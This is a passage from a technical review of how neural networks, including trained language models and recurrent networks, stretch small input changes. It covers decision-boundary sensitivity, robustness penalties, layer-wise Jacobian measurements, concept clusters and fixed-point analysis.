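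Their theory agrees with that of Storm and colleagues in the limit of infinite width. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, magnification depends only on the length of the input vector. This remains true under *lazy* training, in which the hidden weights barely move. The two sets of results are compatible if a ridge forms only when training changes the hidden layers substantially. Width would then matter because very wide networks can often solve a task without such changes.

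### Digits and photographs

For a harder test, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on the MNIST digits, reaching 98.88% accuracy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so they could not plot the input space directly. Instead, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output layer, retrained only those two layers, and used the two neurons' values as coordinates. The images formed ten clusters, one per digit. Exponents were small or negative at the centres of the clusters and larger around them.

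Test images with larger exponents were also more likely to be misclassified, and the predictions for them were more uncertain. Storm and colleagues measured uncertainty by training ten networks from different starting weights, averaging their predicted probabilities and computing the entropy of the average, which is high if the probability is spread over several digits. In another test, they altered an image of a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell beyond it. They did not test whether the exponent predicts errors better than the network's output probabilities, which require no extra computation.

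The largest network Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network that reached 92% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They gradually blended one photograph into another, such as a horse into a frog, and measured magnification along the way. Magnification was greatest near the point where the predicted class changed, and the contrast with other points increased from the first block of layers to the last. It did not rise in blends of three correctly classified images from the same class. Wrongly placed boundaries were also magnified. The same pattern appeared in a network trained without labels by Barlow Twins, but not clearly in one trained by SimCLR, another label-free method.

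*Categorical perception* is the tendency of people and animals to distinguish stimuli better near the border between two categories than well inside one. According to *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), efficient learning makes this unavoidable. The sensitivity of the neural activity should follow the sensitivity of category membership, which is high where a small change in the stimulus makes another category more likely. This is a general reason to expect expansion at boundaries, but it describes optimal learning, and whether a given layer of a network behaves this way depends on how the network was trained.

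### Two classes, and why the loss function matters

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out a case in which everything has an exact formula. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two class means. Let r be the distance from this surface, positive on the side of class 1, and let

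α = (distance between the class means) / σ².

The log odds of class 1, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of class 0, equal the difference between the logarithms of the two Gaussian densities. The squared terms in r cancel, which leaves α · r. The true probability of class 1 is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr)),

and its slope is

α · p · (1 − p) = (α/4) · sech²(αr/2),

where sech² is a bell-shaped curve with height 1 at zero. A classifier that predicts the true probability is thus most sensitive exactly at the boundary, and the most stretched direction runs straight across it.

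The ridge can disappear one step earlier in the network, at the *logit*, the number the last layer produces before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. Most classifiers minimise *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct class, averaged over the data. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so the best logit is the log odds, α · r. Its slope is α everywhere, which leaves no ridge. Training the logit to match labels of +1 and −1 by squared error instead keeps the ridge, because the best logit is then the average label, tanh(αr/2), whose slope, (α/2) · sech²(αr/2), peaks at the boundary.

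For α = 4, which describes two clouds with standard deviation 1 and means 4 apart, the values are:

| Distance r from the boundary | Probability of class 1 | Slope of the probability | Slope of the logit (cross-entropy) | Slope of the logit (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.003 |

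The two training methods give the same boundary and classify each input the same way. With cross-entropy, the ridge in the probability's sensitivity comes entirely from the sigmoid, which is steepest at one half. The slope α · p · (1 − p) depends on the input only through p. In this setting, ranking inputs by sensitivity therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how close p is to one half, so computing the Jacobian would add no useful information for a monitor.

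Real networks can come close to these formulas. Panahi and colleagues trained a tanh network with four hidden neurons on 20,000 points, using cross-entropy loss and α = 2. The slope of its predicted probability reached a maximum of 0.507, compared with 0.5 from the formula, and the slope's profile across the boundary had a correlation of 0.998 with the formula's.

Under ideal cross-entropy training, the logit always equals the true log odds, so its slope is constant only when the log odds are linear in the input, as in this example. If two Gaussian clouds in a plane share a centre but differ in spread, the boundary is a circle, and the slope of the log odds grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, without peaking at the boundary. Storm and colleagues did see a ridge of high sensitivity along their circular boundary, but they trained with squared error, for which the theory predicts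 a ridge in the logit's sensitivity as well.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, even the predicted probabilities can lack a ridge of high sensitivity along the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues placed the class means at equal distances from one another, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. At a point on the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. At the centre, where all three classes tie, a is 1/3, and it approaches 1/2 far from the third class.

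The most stretched direction always runs straight across the boundary. The amount of stretching at the boundary is proportional to a, so it is smallest near the three-way tie. Whether it rises or falls as one steps off the boundary depends on a critical value,

a_c = (√57 − 3)/12 ≈ 0.379.

Above a_c, sensitivity peaks at the boundary, as it does with two classes. Below a_c, sensitivity is lower on the boundary than slightly to either side. Near a three-way tie, the sensitivity is spread almost evenly over two directions. A step towards one class breaks the tie and concentrates more of the sensitivity in a single direction.

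The valley is fairly shallow. At a = 0.35, the equations give a peak about 9% above the boundary value, at a point where the favoured class has a probability of about 0.53. Panahi and colleagues confirmed both cases in a small network trained on 21,000 points. They found a valley at a = 0.35 and a ridge at a = 0.40.

Their general formula also covers many classes. When two classes lead and a very large number of others share the remaining probability in tiny portions, it gives a critical value of about 0.28. This case is closer to a language model choosing between two likely next tokens, although nothing suggests that tokens are arranged as symmetrically as the theory assumes. A search for decision boundaries that looked only for peaks in sensitivity could miss places where the model is choosing among several options.

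### When hidden layers carry the signal

The link to the decision boundary is weaker still in hidden layers, which interpretability researchers usually care about. A change in the input can strongly affect a hidden layer without affecting the output. In a binary classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so only stretching along the direction of those weights affects the decision. Panahi and colleagues call this part of the stretching *task-visible*.

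In one example, a network has two hidden neurons and a decision boundary at x = 0. The first neuron computes tanh(x), the second computes tanh(2(x − 1)), and the output layer uses only the first.

| Position x | Task-visible stretching | Full hidden stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the boundary) | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The classifier is correct, and its task-visible sensitivity peaks at the boundary. But the full hidden exponent is much higher at x = 1, where the decision doesn't change, so someone who saw only the hidden exponents would put the boundary in the wrong place.

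A hidden ridge lies on the boundary if, at every input off the boundary, the full hidden stretching is smaller than the task-visible stretching at the nearest boundary point. In practice, task-visible stretching has to decrease away from the boundary on both sides, and stretching in the ignored directions has to stay small. Ordinary training does not guarantee either condition.

Panahi and colleagues enforced the two conditions by adding a penalty for violating each, plus a third penalty for changing the original network's logits. They tested this on *two moons*, a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. They trained a network with cross-entropy for 500 passes through the data, then trained two copies of it for another 1,000 passes, one with the penalties and one without. In the copy trained without penalties, 924 of 4,813 test points had a larger hidden exponent than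 their nearest boundary point, compared with 6 in the copy trained with them. Accuracy stayed at about 97% in both.

They also report better robustness, citing a rise in the median estimated distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 2.18. This is weak evidence, because the estimate divides the logit by its slope, which assumes the logit is linear. For α = 4 and a point at distance 1 from the boundary, the estimate is exactly 1 with the cross-entropy logit but 6.8 with the squared-error logit. Flattening the logit away from the boundary therefore raises the estimate even if no input is any farther from the boundary. The third penalty was meant to keep the boundary in place, so the true distances probably changed much less than the estimates.

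### Penalising large exponents

If large exponents make a network easy to fool, one could train it to keep them small. *Adversarial attacks* exploit high sensitivity by changing an input slightly to alter the predicted class. Panahi and colleagues cite many earlier studies that limited the sensitivity of ordinary deep networks during training. Two recent studies apply the idea to *neural ODEs*, networks whose state changes continuously according to a learned differential equation. A computer solves the equation in small steps, and a residual network is essentially a neural ODE solved with steps of size 1.

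Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, trained two neural ODE designs on 4,000 two-moons points with a squared-error loss. One used the same equation throughout, and the other used five simpler equations in turn. Both ran for 10 units of time in steps of 0.1. In both designs, ridges of large finite-time Lyapunov exponents followed the decision boundary, but not exactly, because the exponents left out the final linear layer.

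They then added to the loss

γ · average of max(λ, 0.05),

where λ is the largest exponent between time 0 and a chosen time T₁, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Exponents below 0.05 add only a constant, so they have no effect on training. With T₁ = 2, that threshold corresponds to a nudge growing by about 10% over the first two units of time.

Penalising the whole interval reduced the exponents almost everywhere but barely changed the classification, because the final linear layer magnified the smaller differences it received. Penalising only the early part worked better. With T₁ = 2 and γ = 2 in the first design, and T₁ = 6 and γ = 20 in the second, the band of inputs with predicted probabilities near one half became wider, and the classes remained separate. Early penalties also need less computation, which grows with the square of T₁. A penalty up to time 2 needs roughly a twenty-fifth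 of the computation of one up to time 10.

Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves robustness, but they show only plots of the plane and report no success rates for attacks. They define a successful attack as one that changes the predicted class, and a wider band of low confidence does not prevent that unless the boundary also moves away from the data. The wider band does make confident mistakes near the boundary less likely, and it might make attacks easier to notice.

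A related method has been tested against actual attacks. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) encouraged their networks to be *contractive*, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. This is stricter than limiting the largest exponent, because every small difference must shrink. Enforcing this through the Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so they derived a condition on the weights alone and penalised violations of it. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without it on MNIST, and did the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

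| Test images | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, with penalty | Fashion-MNIST, no penalty | Fashion-MNIST, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Mild random noise | 65% | 94% | 75% | 85% |
| Strong random noise | 37% | 62% | 35% | 55% |
| Strongest attack | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The attack in the last row repeatedly follows the network's gradient and can change each pixel by up to 0.03. Penalties of this kind can appear to work when they have only flattened the gradients that the attack relies on. In that case, attacks designed on an unpenalised network should do more damage than attacks designed on the penalised network itself. They did less damage on MNIST, where the penalised networks kept 89% accuracy against attacks designed on an unpenalised network and 65% against direct attacks.

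The gain in robustness therefore seems real, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. But Zakwan and colleagues compared their networks only with unpenalised ones, so it is unclear whether contraction works better than simpler ways of limiting the weights, or than training on attacked images. The penalised networks also still misclassified three quarters of the attacked Fashion-MNIST images.

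### From small classifiers to large models

One counterexample refutes a general claim, even if it is a network with only two hidden neurons. The theory of Panahi and colleagues therefore shows that, in networks of any size, a peak in sensitivity need not mark a decision boundary, and a boundary need not have a peak. It also implies that a study of a larger model should report the layer at which it measured the exponent, the loss function, and how much of the stretching reaches the output.

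Toy examples cannot establish how often large models are most sensitive at the decision boundary. The exact formulas assume Gaussian classes and perfect training, and the experiments on photographs covered only thin slices of a very large space of images. Most points on the straight line between a photograph of a horse and one of a frog are images that no camera would produce. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that a ResNet-34 was the largest model they could feasibly analyse, and it is tiny compared with current language models.

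The largest exponent describes only one direction, but an ordinary photograph lies close to the decision boundary in dozens of directions at once. Two-dimensional diagrams don't show this, because most points in a plane lie well away from the boundary and usually have one shortest path to it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs. For each, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to cross the boundary were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

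Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature far more than architecture or accuracy did. Training on attacked images moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Two equally accurate models may therefore have quite different sensitivity.

Language models add a difficulty that none of these classifiers has, because they are trained to separate next tokens, whereas the people monitoring them want to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, or normal behaviour from that of a hijacked agent. The same token can begin a true sentence or a false one, so even a perfect map of the boundaries between tokens would not necessarily show where the model switches between these behaviours.

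## Measurements of the forward pass in trained language models

The weights of a trained language model are no longer random, and its inputs are too varied to map its sensitivity point by point. Since 2025, however, several groups have measured how small changes travel through the layers of open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The groups used different definitions, so their results are not directly comparable.

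### Layers stretch more, but the stack barely does

Pythia, a family of open language models, includes weights saved at many points in training. Farid used these checkpoints to follow Lyapunov exponents from random weights to the final training step, 143,000, in two models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers and the other with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. The inputs were eight short sentence openings, each cut or repeated to fill 16 tokens. Farid treated the 16 token vectors as one state and estimated both the per-layer and whole-stack exponents by power iteration.

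The published per-layer exponents include an adjustment. The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, and a nudge that grows at the same rate as the state is no larger relative to it. Farid therefore reports

adjusted exponent = ln(largest stretching by the layer) − ln(length of state after / length of state before).

The whole-stack exponent has no such adjustment. Farid also divides it by the average unadjusted per-layer exponent. This alignment ratio equals 1 if the most stretched directions line up perfectly from layer to layer.

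| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per-layer exponent, adjusted | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent, unadjusted | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Average per-layer exponent, unadjusted | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Whole-stack exponent, adjusted | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

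The first three rows are Farid's figures. The last two are derived from them and are approximate because of rounding. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by the alignment ratio gives the unadjusted per-layer average. The difference between this and the adjusted average is the state's growth per layer, which one can also subtract from the whole-stack exponent to adjust it.

Beyond the growth of the state, training raised a typical layer's maximum stretching from about twofold to about tenfold. The effect on the full stack was much smaller. In the 70M model, a nudge in the most sensitive direction grew about 190-fold over all six layers before training and about 750-fold after. If each layer's most stretched output had lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most, the trained model would have stretched the nudge by a factor of about 100 million. When the growth of the state is factored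 out, training hardly changed the whole-stack exponent.

In the 70M model, the whole-stack exponent stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 onwards, less than 3% of the way through training, while the per-layer average was still rising at the last checkpoint. Early on, though, the last layer's exponent had fallen from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128.

Both models are very small, and eight prompts of 16 tokens are weak evidence about long documents or conversations. Power iteration approaches the true maximum from below, so Farid's ten rounds may underestimate it. Farid did not test whether any of these numbers predict a model's behaviour, and lists as an open question whether the alignment ratio predicts robustness or the success of model edits.

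### Which parts of a layer stretch

A transformer layer has two sub-blocks, attention and the per-token *feed-forward network*, with normalisation before each. Jaca and colleagues measured each part separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and got qualitatively the same results in the larger Phi-4-mini.

In every layer, the feed-forward network stretches nudges in at least one direction. For a nudge in a random direction, the mean squared stretching (the trained counterpart of χ₁) is above 1 in all but the first few layers and rises towards the end. Jaca and colleagues predicted this value well from only the sizes of the weight matrices and the average squared activations, with the main errors in the second and third layers. Some mean-field reasoning therefore still works after training, if one uses the measured activations.

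Attention also has a largest singular value above 1 in every layer, and this value grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A nudge can affect attention by changing the vectors it averages or the weights of the average. Jaca and colleagues attribute the amplification to the weights, because an average cannot stretch what it averages. That is true for each output token, but not for the text as a whole. If all N tokens attend only to the first one, a nudge of length 1 to the first token's vector is copied to N outputs, and the combined length of the copies is √N. Copying could therefore explain at least part of the growth.

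Normalisation works against the stretching. The usual form divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size S. Leaving aside its trainable scaling factors, its effect on a small nudge is

nudge afterwards = (nudge − the part of it along the vector) / S.

If earlier sub-blocks have enlarged the vector tenfold, nudges therefore reach the next sub-block shrunk by the same factor. The formula shrinks nudges only if S is above 1. If S is below 1, it magnifies them, which may matter in early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that most of its 4,096 coordinates start small and grow with depth. The residual connection carries forward the part of the nudge that normalisation removes.

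Jaca and colleagues then nudged a token's starting vector and followed the resulting difference through the whole network. The difference grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial nudge, so the Jacobian is a good approximation for changes of this size. For very small nudges, rounding in the model's 16-bit arithmetic kept the difference from falling below a minimum size.

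The shrinkage in the late layers is surprising because the feed-forward networks stretch differences most in those layers. But a sub-block's output can cancel part of a difference already in the residual stream, so a large exponent for one component does not show that the whole model is becoming more sensitive at that depth.

### Complete Jacobians of larger models

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again for 1,000 passages. The full Jacobian shows how a layer stretches every direction, while power iteration finds only the most stretched one. For OLMo, the paper repeated the measurement at three points in training, including the random starting weights, which let it separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

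Fernando and Guitchounts examined eigenvalues as well as singular values. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, and a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a plane in which the matrix also rotates vectors. About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which they interpreted as a sign that the models route information through rotations. But random matrices have nearly the same proportion. By a standard result of random-matrix theory, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues, so almost 99% are complex.

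Differences between layers are more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that each layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which stretches without rotating, and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. A layer's Jacobian is the sum of the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection, and the Jacobian of the layer's update. Late layers look symmetric mostly because the update's share of this sum falls with depth. With the identity removed, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

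In untrained OLMo, all layers after the first were nearly symmetric, so they did little more than copy their input. Training changed this, especially in the early and middle layers. That fits Farid's finding that training makes individual layers stretch more.

Multiplying the Jacobians together gave the most striking result. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over different directions with the *effective rank*,

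effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σ sⱼ²

and the sᵢ are the singular values. If k directions are stretched equally and the rest vanish, the effective rank is k. It was 436 for Llama's last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. For the whole of OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive the forward pass. The effective rank does not support such a strong claim, because it measures how much a few directions dominate the others, not whether the others are lost. A network that multiplied one direction by 100 and left the other 4,095 unchanged would have an effective rank of about 20, even though no direction would be weakened.

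Fernando and Guitchounts traced part of the concentration to *non-normality*, which means that a matrix's eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) is an extreme case. Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, but applying it once can stretch a vector tenfold. When they removed the non-normal part of each Llama Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The same operation made little difference in untrained OLMo. They altered the matrices but not the running model, so the experiment does not show how the model would behave without this structure.

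The study also linked the Jacobians to groups of coordinates that tend to be active together. Coordinates connected to several groups were amplified more than others in 24 of 32 layers of trained OLMo, and in none before training. The effects were moderate, and in most of the affected layers of Gemma these coordinates were amplified less than others. The groups already explained more of the Jacobian's variation than random groups did in every layer of the untrained model, so they reflect the model's architecture rather than training.

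Two of Fernando and Guitchounts's choices limit all these results. They passed one token at a time through each layer, with no other tokens to attend to, so their Jacobians leave out all influence of one token on another. They also averaged 1,000 Jacobians before computing the eigenvalues. Ostrow and colleagues, in their theory of the Jacobian lens, compared averaged with individual Jacobians in four open models and found that the singular values of the two can differ greatly.

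### Do the measurements agree?

| Study | State | Part of the network | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 16 tokens together | Layers and whole stack | Most stretched direction |
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) | One token on its own | Layers and their products | All directions |
| Jaca and colleagues, Jacobians | One token, or the whole text for attention | Sub-blocks without the residual connection | Most stretched direction and, for feed-forward networks, the average |
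| Jaca and colleagues, finite nudges | One token's starting vector | Complete network | Small changes around the vector |

Allowing for these differences, the studies mostly agree that single layers, or parts of layers, can stretch some directions strongly, and that the complete network stretches far less than the product of its layers' stretching would imply. They seem to disagree about alignment between layers. Farid's ratio fell by about half during training. Fernando and Guitchounts compared one layer's most stretched output directions with the input directions that the next layer stretches most, and found an overlap close to chance both before and after training.

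Both can be right, because Farid's ratio also depends on how many directions a layer stretches. If a layer stretches 2,048 of 4,096 directions, a nudge in a random direction has, on average, half its squared length in the stretched directions. If the layer stretches only one direction, almost none of the squared length lies there. Training can therefore lower the ratio by concentrating each layer's stretching in fewer directions, without changing how layers line up. The fall in effective rank suggests that something like this happens, though nobody has computed both measures on the same model.

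The idea that normalisation keeps transformers at the edge of chaos is harder to reconcile with these results. It comes from Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, who found that their best-performing models had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. Jaca and colleagues cite this as a finding about transformers in general, but Tomihari and Karakida studied models that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. One of their designs follows the rule

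next X = normalise(X + η · (C + attention(X))),

where X holds the token vectors, C is the original input and η is a step size. They proved that the Jacobian of this rule has a largest singular value of at most

(g/R) · (1 + η · J),

where g is the largest trainable scaling factor, R is the smallest length of any token vector before normalisation, and J is the largest singular value of attention's own Jacobian. Longer vectors therefore mean a smaller bound.

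The bound depends on normalising the state itself after every update. Most current language models normalise only the copy that each sub-block reads, so the state keeps growing. Whether such a model looks critical depends on whether one subtracts this growth. Farid's whole-stack exponents of 1.1 and 0.58 are well above zero, but with the growth subtracted they drop to between 0.1 and 0.4, which amounts to less than a tenfold stretching over the full depth. The adjusted values were about as low before training, so they are no evidence that learning moves a model towards the edge of chaos.

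### Do tokens gather as depth increases?

A separate body of theory follows the tokens rather than small nudges. Attention's averaging pulls token vectors together, most strongly those that already point in similar directions. In a simplified model with two-dimensional vectors of fixed length, each token is just an angle ψ, and it changes with depth at the rate

change in ψᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) · Σⱼ e^(β cos(ψⱼ − ψᵢ)) · sin(ψⱼ − ψᵢ),

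where Zᵢ is the sum of the exponential weights and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. At β = 0 this is a standard model of how metronomes on a shared board fall into step, and all tokens end up pointing the same way. At large β, several clusters can persist for a very long time before they merge.

Farid tested this prediction in GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019, with 20 prompts. The *order parameter* ρ is the length of the average of all token vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It equals 1 if all token vectors point the same way, and its square is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself.

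With random weights, ρ rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the simplified model and the theory of rank collapse both predict. In the trained model, the similarity was already high at the start (ρ = 0.81) and stayed roughly constant, between 0.76 and 0.87. The simplified model does not explain why training has this effect.

That model leaves out the learned query, key and value projections, the feed-forward networks and the finite depth. Farid suggests that these might resist synchronization, as metronomes with different natural speeds do, but did not test this. A high ρ also doesn't mean that the tokens in a trained model carry the same information. Trained language models have a few very large activations that barely depend on the input. If many tokens share these activations, the tokens' vectors will point in similar directions even if all their other coordinates differ.

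### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose that the layers of a language model pull all prompts about one concept towards an attractor for that concept. They model the layers as an *iterated function system*, a set of maps that each bring every pair of points closer together. Applying the system repeatedly moves any starting set towards the same final set, called its attractor.

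Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B 28 prompts, seven each about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings. The prompts in each group shared almost no keywords, but at layer 24 their internal states formed four clusters. Prompts about programming languages clustered at layer 19, those about literature at layer 18 and those about natural languages at layer 27. Chytas and Singh also averaged the states in a cluster and passed the result through the model's output layer. The Harry Potter average produced "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign, and the Lord of the Rings average produced "Auckland". Neither the pound sign nor Auckland appeared in the prompts.

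To connect the clusters with the mathematics, they fitted a single map for each concept,

next V = M · V + t,

which they applied repeatedly to the states at layer 0, choosing the matrix M, the vector t and the number of repetitions so that the results landed near the observed states at the later layer. This is a weak test, because they required M to shrink distances and so could not have found anything else. The requirement even allows M = 0, which sends every prompt straight to t. If t is the centre of the cluster, the fit will be good whenever the cluster is tight, no matter how the model produced it.

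The practical results don't depend on this theory. Chytas and Singh made a model refuse questions about particular fictional authors. They stored the average layer-24 state for each author and blocked any response whose state had a high enough cosine similarity to a stored average. On the smallest of three test sets, the overlap between the model's responses and the answers it was supposed to withhold fell from 97.7% to 0.5%, with no loss of general ability. On the largest set it fell only to 19.5%, compared with 6.9% for a competing method that needs training and examples of what to keep. These figures come from specifically chosen thresholds, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

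Chytas and Singh also apply their averages to translating between programming languages, reducing false statements and generating synthetic data, and report results that match or exceed those of specialised methods. These uses do not depend on any dynamics. Comparing a state with the average of labelled examples is one of the simplest ways to build a linear classifier, so the method is closely related to probing.

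Other measurements are evidence against the attractor interpretation. An iterated function system requires maps that shrink every difference, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that between 17% and 30% of the eigenvalues in the middle layers of the same model had magnitudes above 1, so those layers enlarge some differences. The differences between prompts about one subject might still shrink, but that would show only that the model discards some of their wording. Clusters in cosine similarity do not prove shrinking either, because activations grow with depth, and two vectors can move farther apart even as their directions become more similar.

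States that reach an attractor also have to stay there, and a few dozen layers can hardly show that they do. Chytas and Singh's clusters are clearest at one layer, which varies with the kind of concept, and the remaining layers turn the states into different next words. "Cluster" is an accurate name for what they observed. A cluster whose states stay close together over many layers could be called *metastable*, meaning long-lived but not permanent.

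Similar doubts apply to the 2025 study by Fernando and Guitchounts, who describe Llama's lower layers as "attractor-like". They moved the state for one prompt to various points on the plane that captures the most variation in the activations, then followed its path through the later layers. A return to the usual path would show that the model corrects some disturbances, but the plane covers only two of 4,096 dimensions.

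They also report that single coordinates trace "unstable periodic orbits". Their evidence is that when a coordinate's value is plotted against its rate of change, the path circles 10.7 times on average over 64 half-layers. Anything that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the path moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. The count shows that a typical coordinate rises and falls about ten times across the model. This is not a periodic orbit, because that would require the same rule at every layer.

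## Attractor analysis of recurrent and looped networks

Fixed points, cycles and basins describe what happens to a state when the same rule acts on it repeatedly. Looped transformers meet this condition because they repeat a block of layers. *Recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one element at a time, also meet it because they use the same weights at every step.

The rule of a recurrent network is

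next h = F(h, x),

where h is the internal state and x is the current element of the input. F stays the same throughout. If the input is absent or constant, the network is a map in the classical sense, and one can look for the states at which it comes to rest.

### Finding fixed points and reading their eigenvalues

Running a network until it settles finds only attractors. It almost always misses *saddles*, fixed points that attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this by turning the search into a minimisation. For a network whose state x changes at the rate F(x), they defined

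q(x) = ½ · |F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. An optimizer starts from many states that the network visits while doing its task, and adjusts each one to reduce q. Some searches end at *slow points*, where q is tiny but not zero. These can matter as much as fixed points, because a state that barely moves for the length of a task might as well be at rest.

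Near such a point, a small deviation δ changes at the rate J · δ, where J is the Jacobian of F. Each eigenvector of J is a pattern of deviation that evolves independently of the others. A pattern with a real eigenvalue λ scales as e^(λt), so it dies out if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and persists if λ is near zero. In a network that updates in discrete steps, each step multiplies the deviation by λ, so it dies out if the magnitude of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

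Two neurons that excite each other can store one bit:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 2 · tanh(x₂)
rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + 2 · tanh(x₁)

| Fixed point (x₁, x₂) | Eigenvalues | Role |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.92, −1.92) | −0.83 and −1.17 | Attractor that stores "off" |
| (0, 0) | +1 and −3 | Saddle |
| (1.92, 1.92) | −0.83 and −1.17 | Attractor that stores "on" |

The saddle attracts states on the line x₁ = −x₂, and this line separates the two basins. The final value of the bit therefore depends only on the sign of x₁ + x₂ when an input pulse ends. In the "off" state the sum is −3.83. A sudden pulse that adds 1.5 to both neurons raises it to −0.83, so the network returns to "off". A pulse that adds 2 to both neurons flips the bit, and so does one that adds 4 to a single neuron. The eigenvalue of +1 makes deviations from the saddle grow by a factor of e per unit of time, so a pulse that only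 just crosses the line flips the bit slowly.

Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network that was trained rather than designed. They trained 1,000 randomly connected neurons to store three bits, each set by pulses on its own input line. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To check that the network uses the saddles to switch between memories, they gradually increased the size of a pulse that flips one bit. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to push the state past it to the new memory.

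The method also works where the network's state never comes near a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 neurons to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues for these directions were complex, so deviations rotate as they grow, and the predicted speed of rotation closely matched the required frequency. These tasks were deliberately simple, and they left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

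### How recurrent networks add up evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to real text. They trained four types of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps.

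With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. Such a curve is called a *line attractor*. Nearby states quickly move onto it and then hardly move at all, so the position along the curve can store a running total. In this network, the total is the evidence that a review is positive.

The eigenvalues show how long each pattern of activity lasts. After k words, the share that remains is |λ|^k, or e^(−k/τ), where

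τ = 1/|ln |λ||

is the memory time in words, the counterpart of the depth scale ξ in untrained networks. The slowest pattern had a memory time of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the others less. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest pattern retains 84% of what the first word contributed, a pattern with τ = 100 retains 17%, and one with τ = 10 retains essentially nothing.

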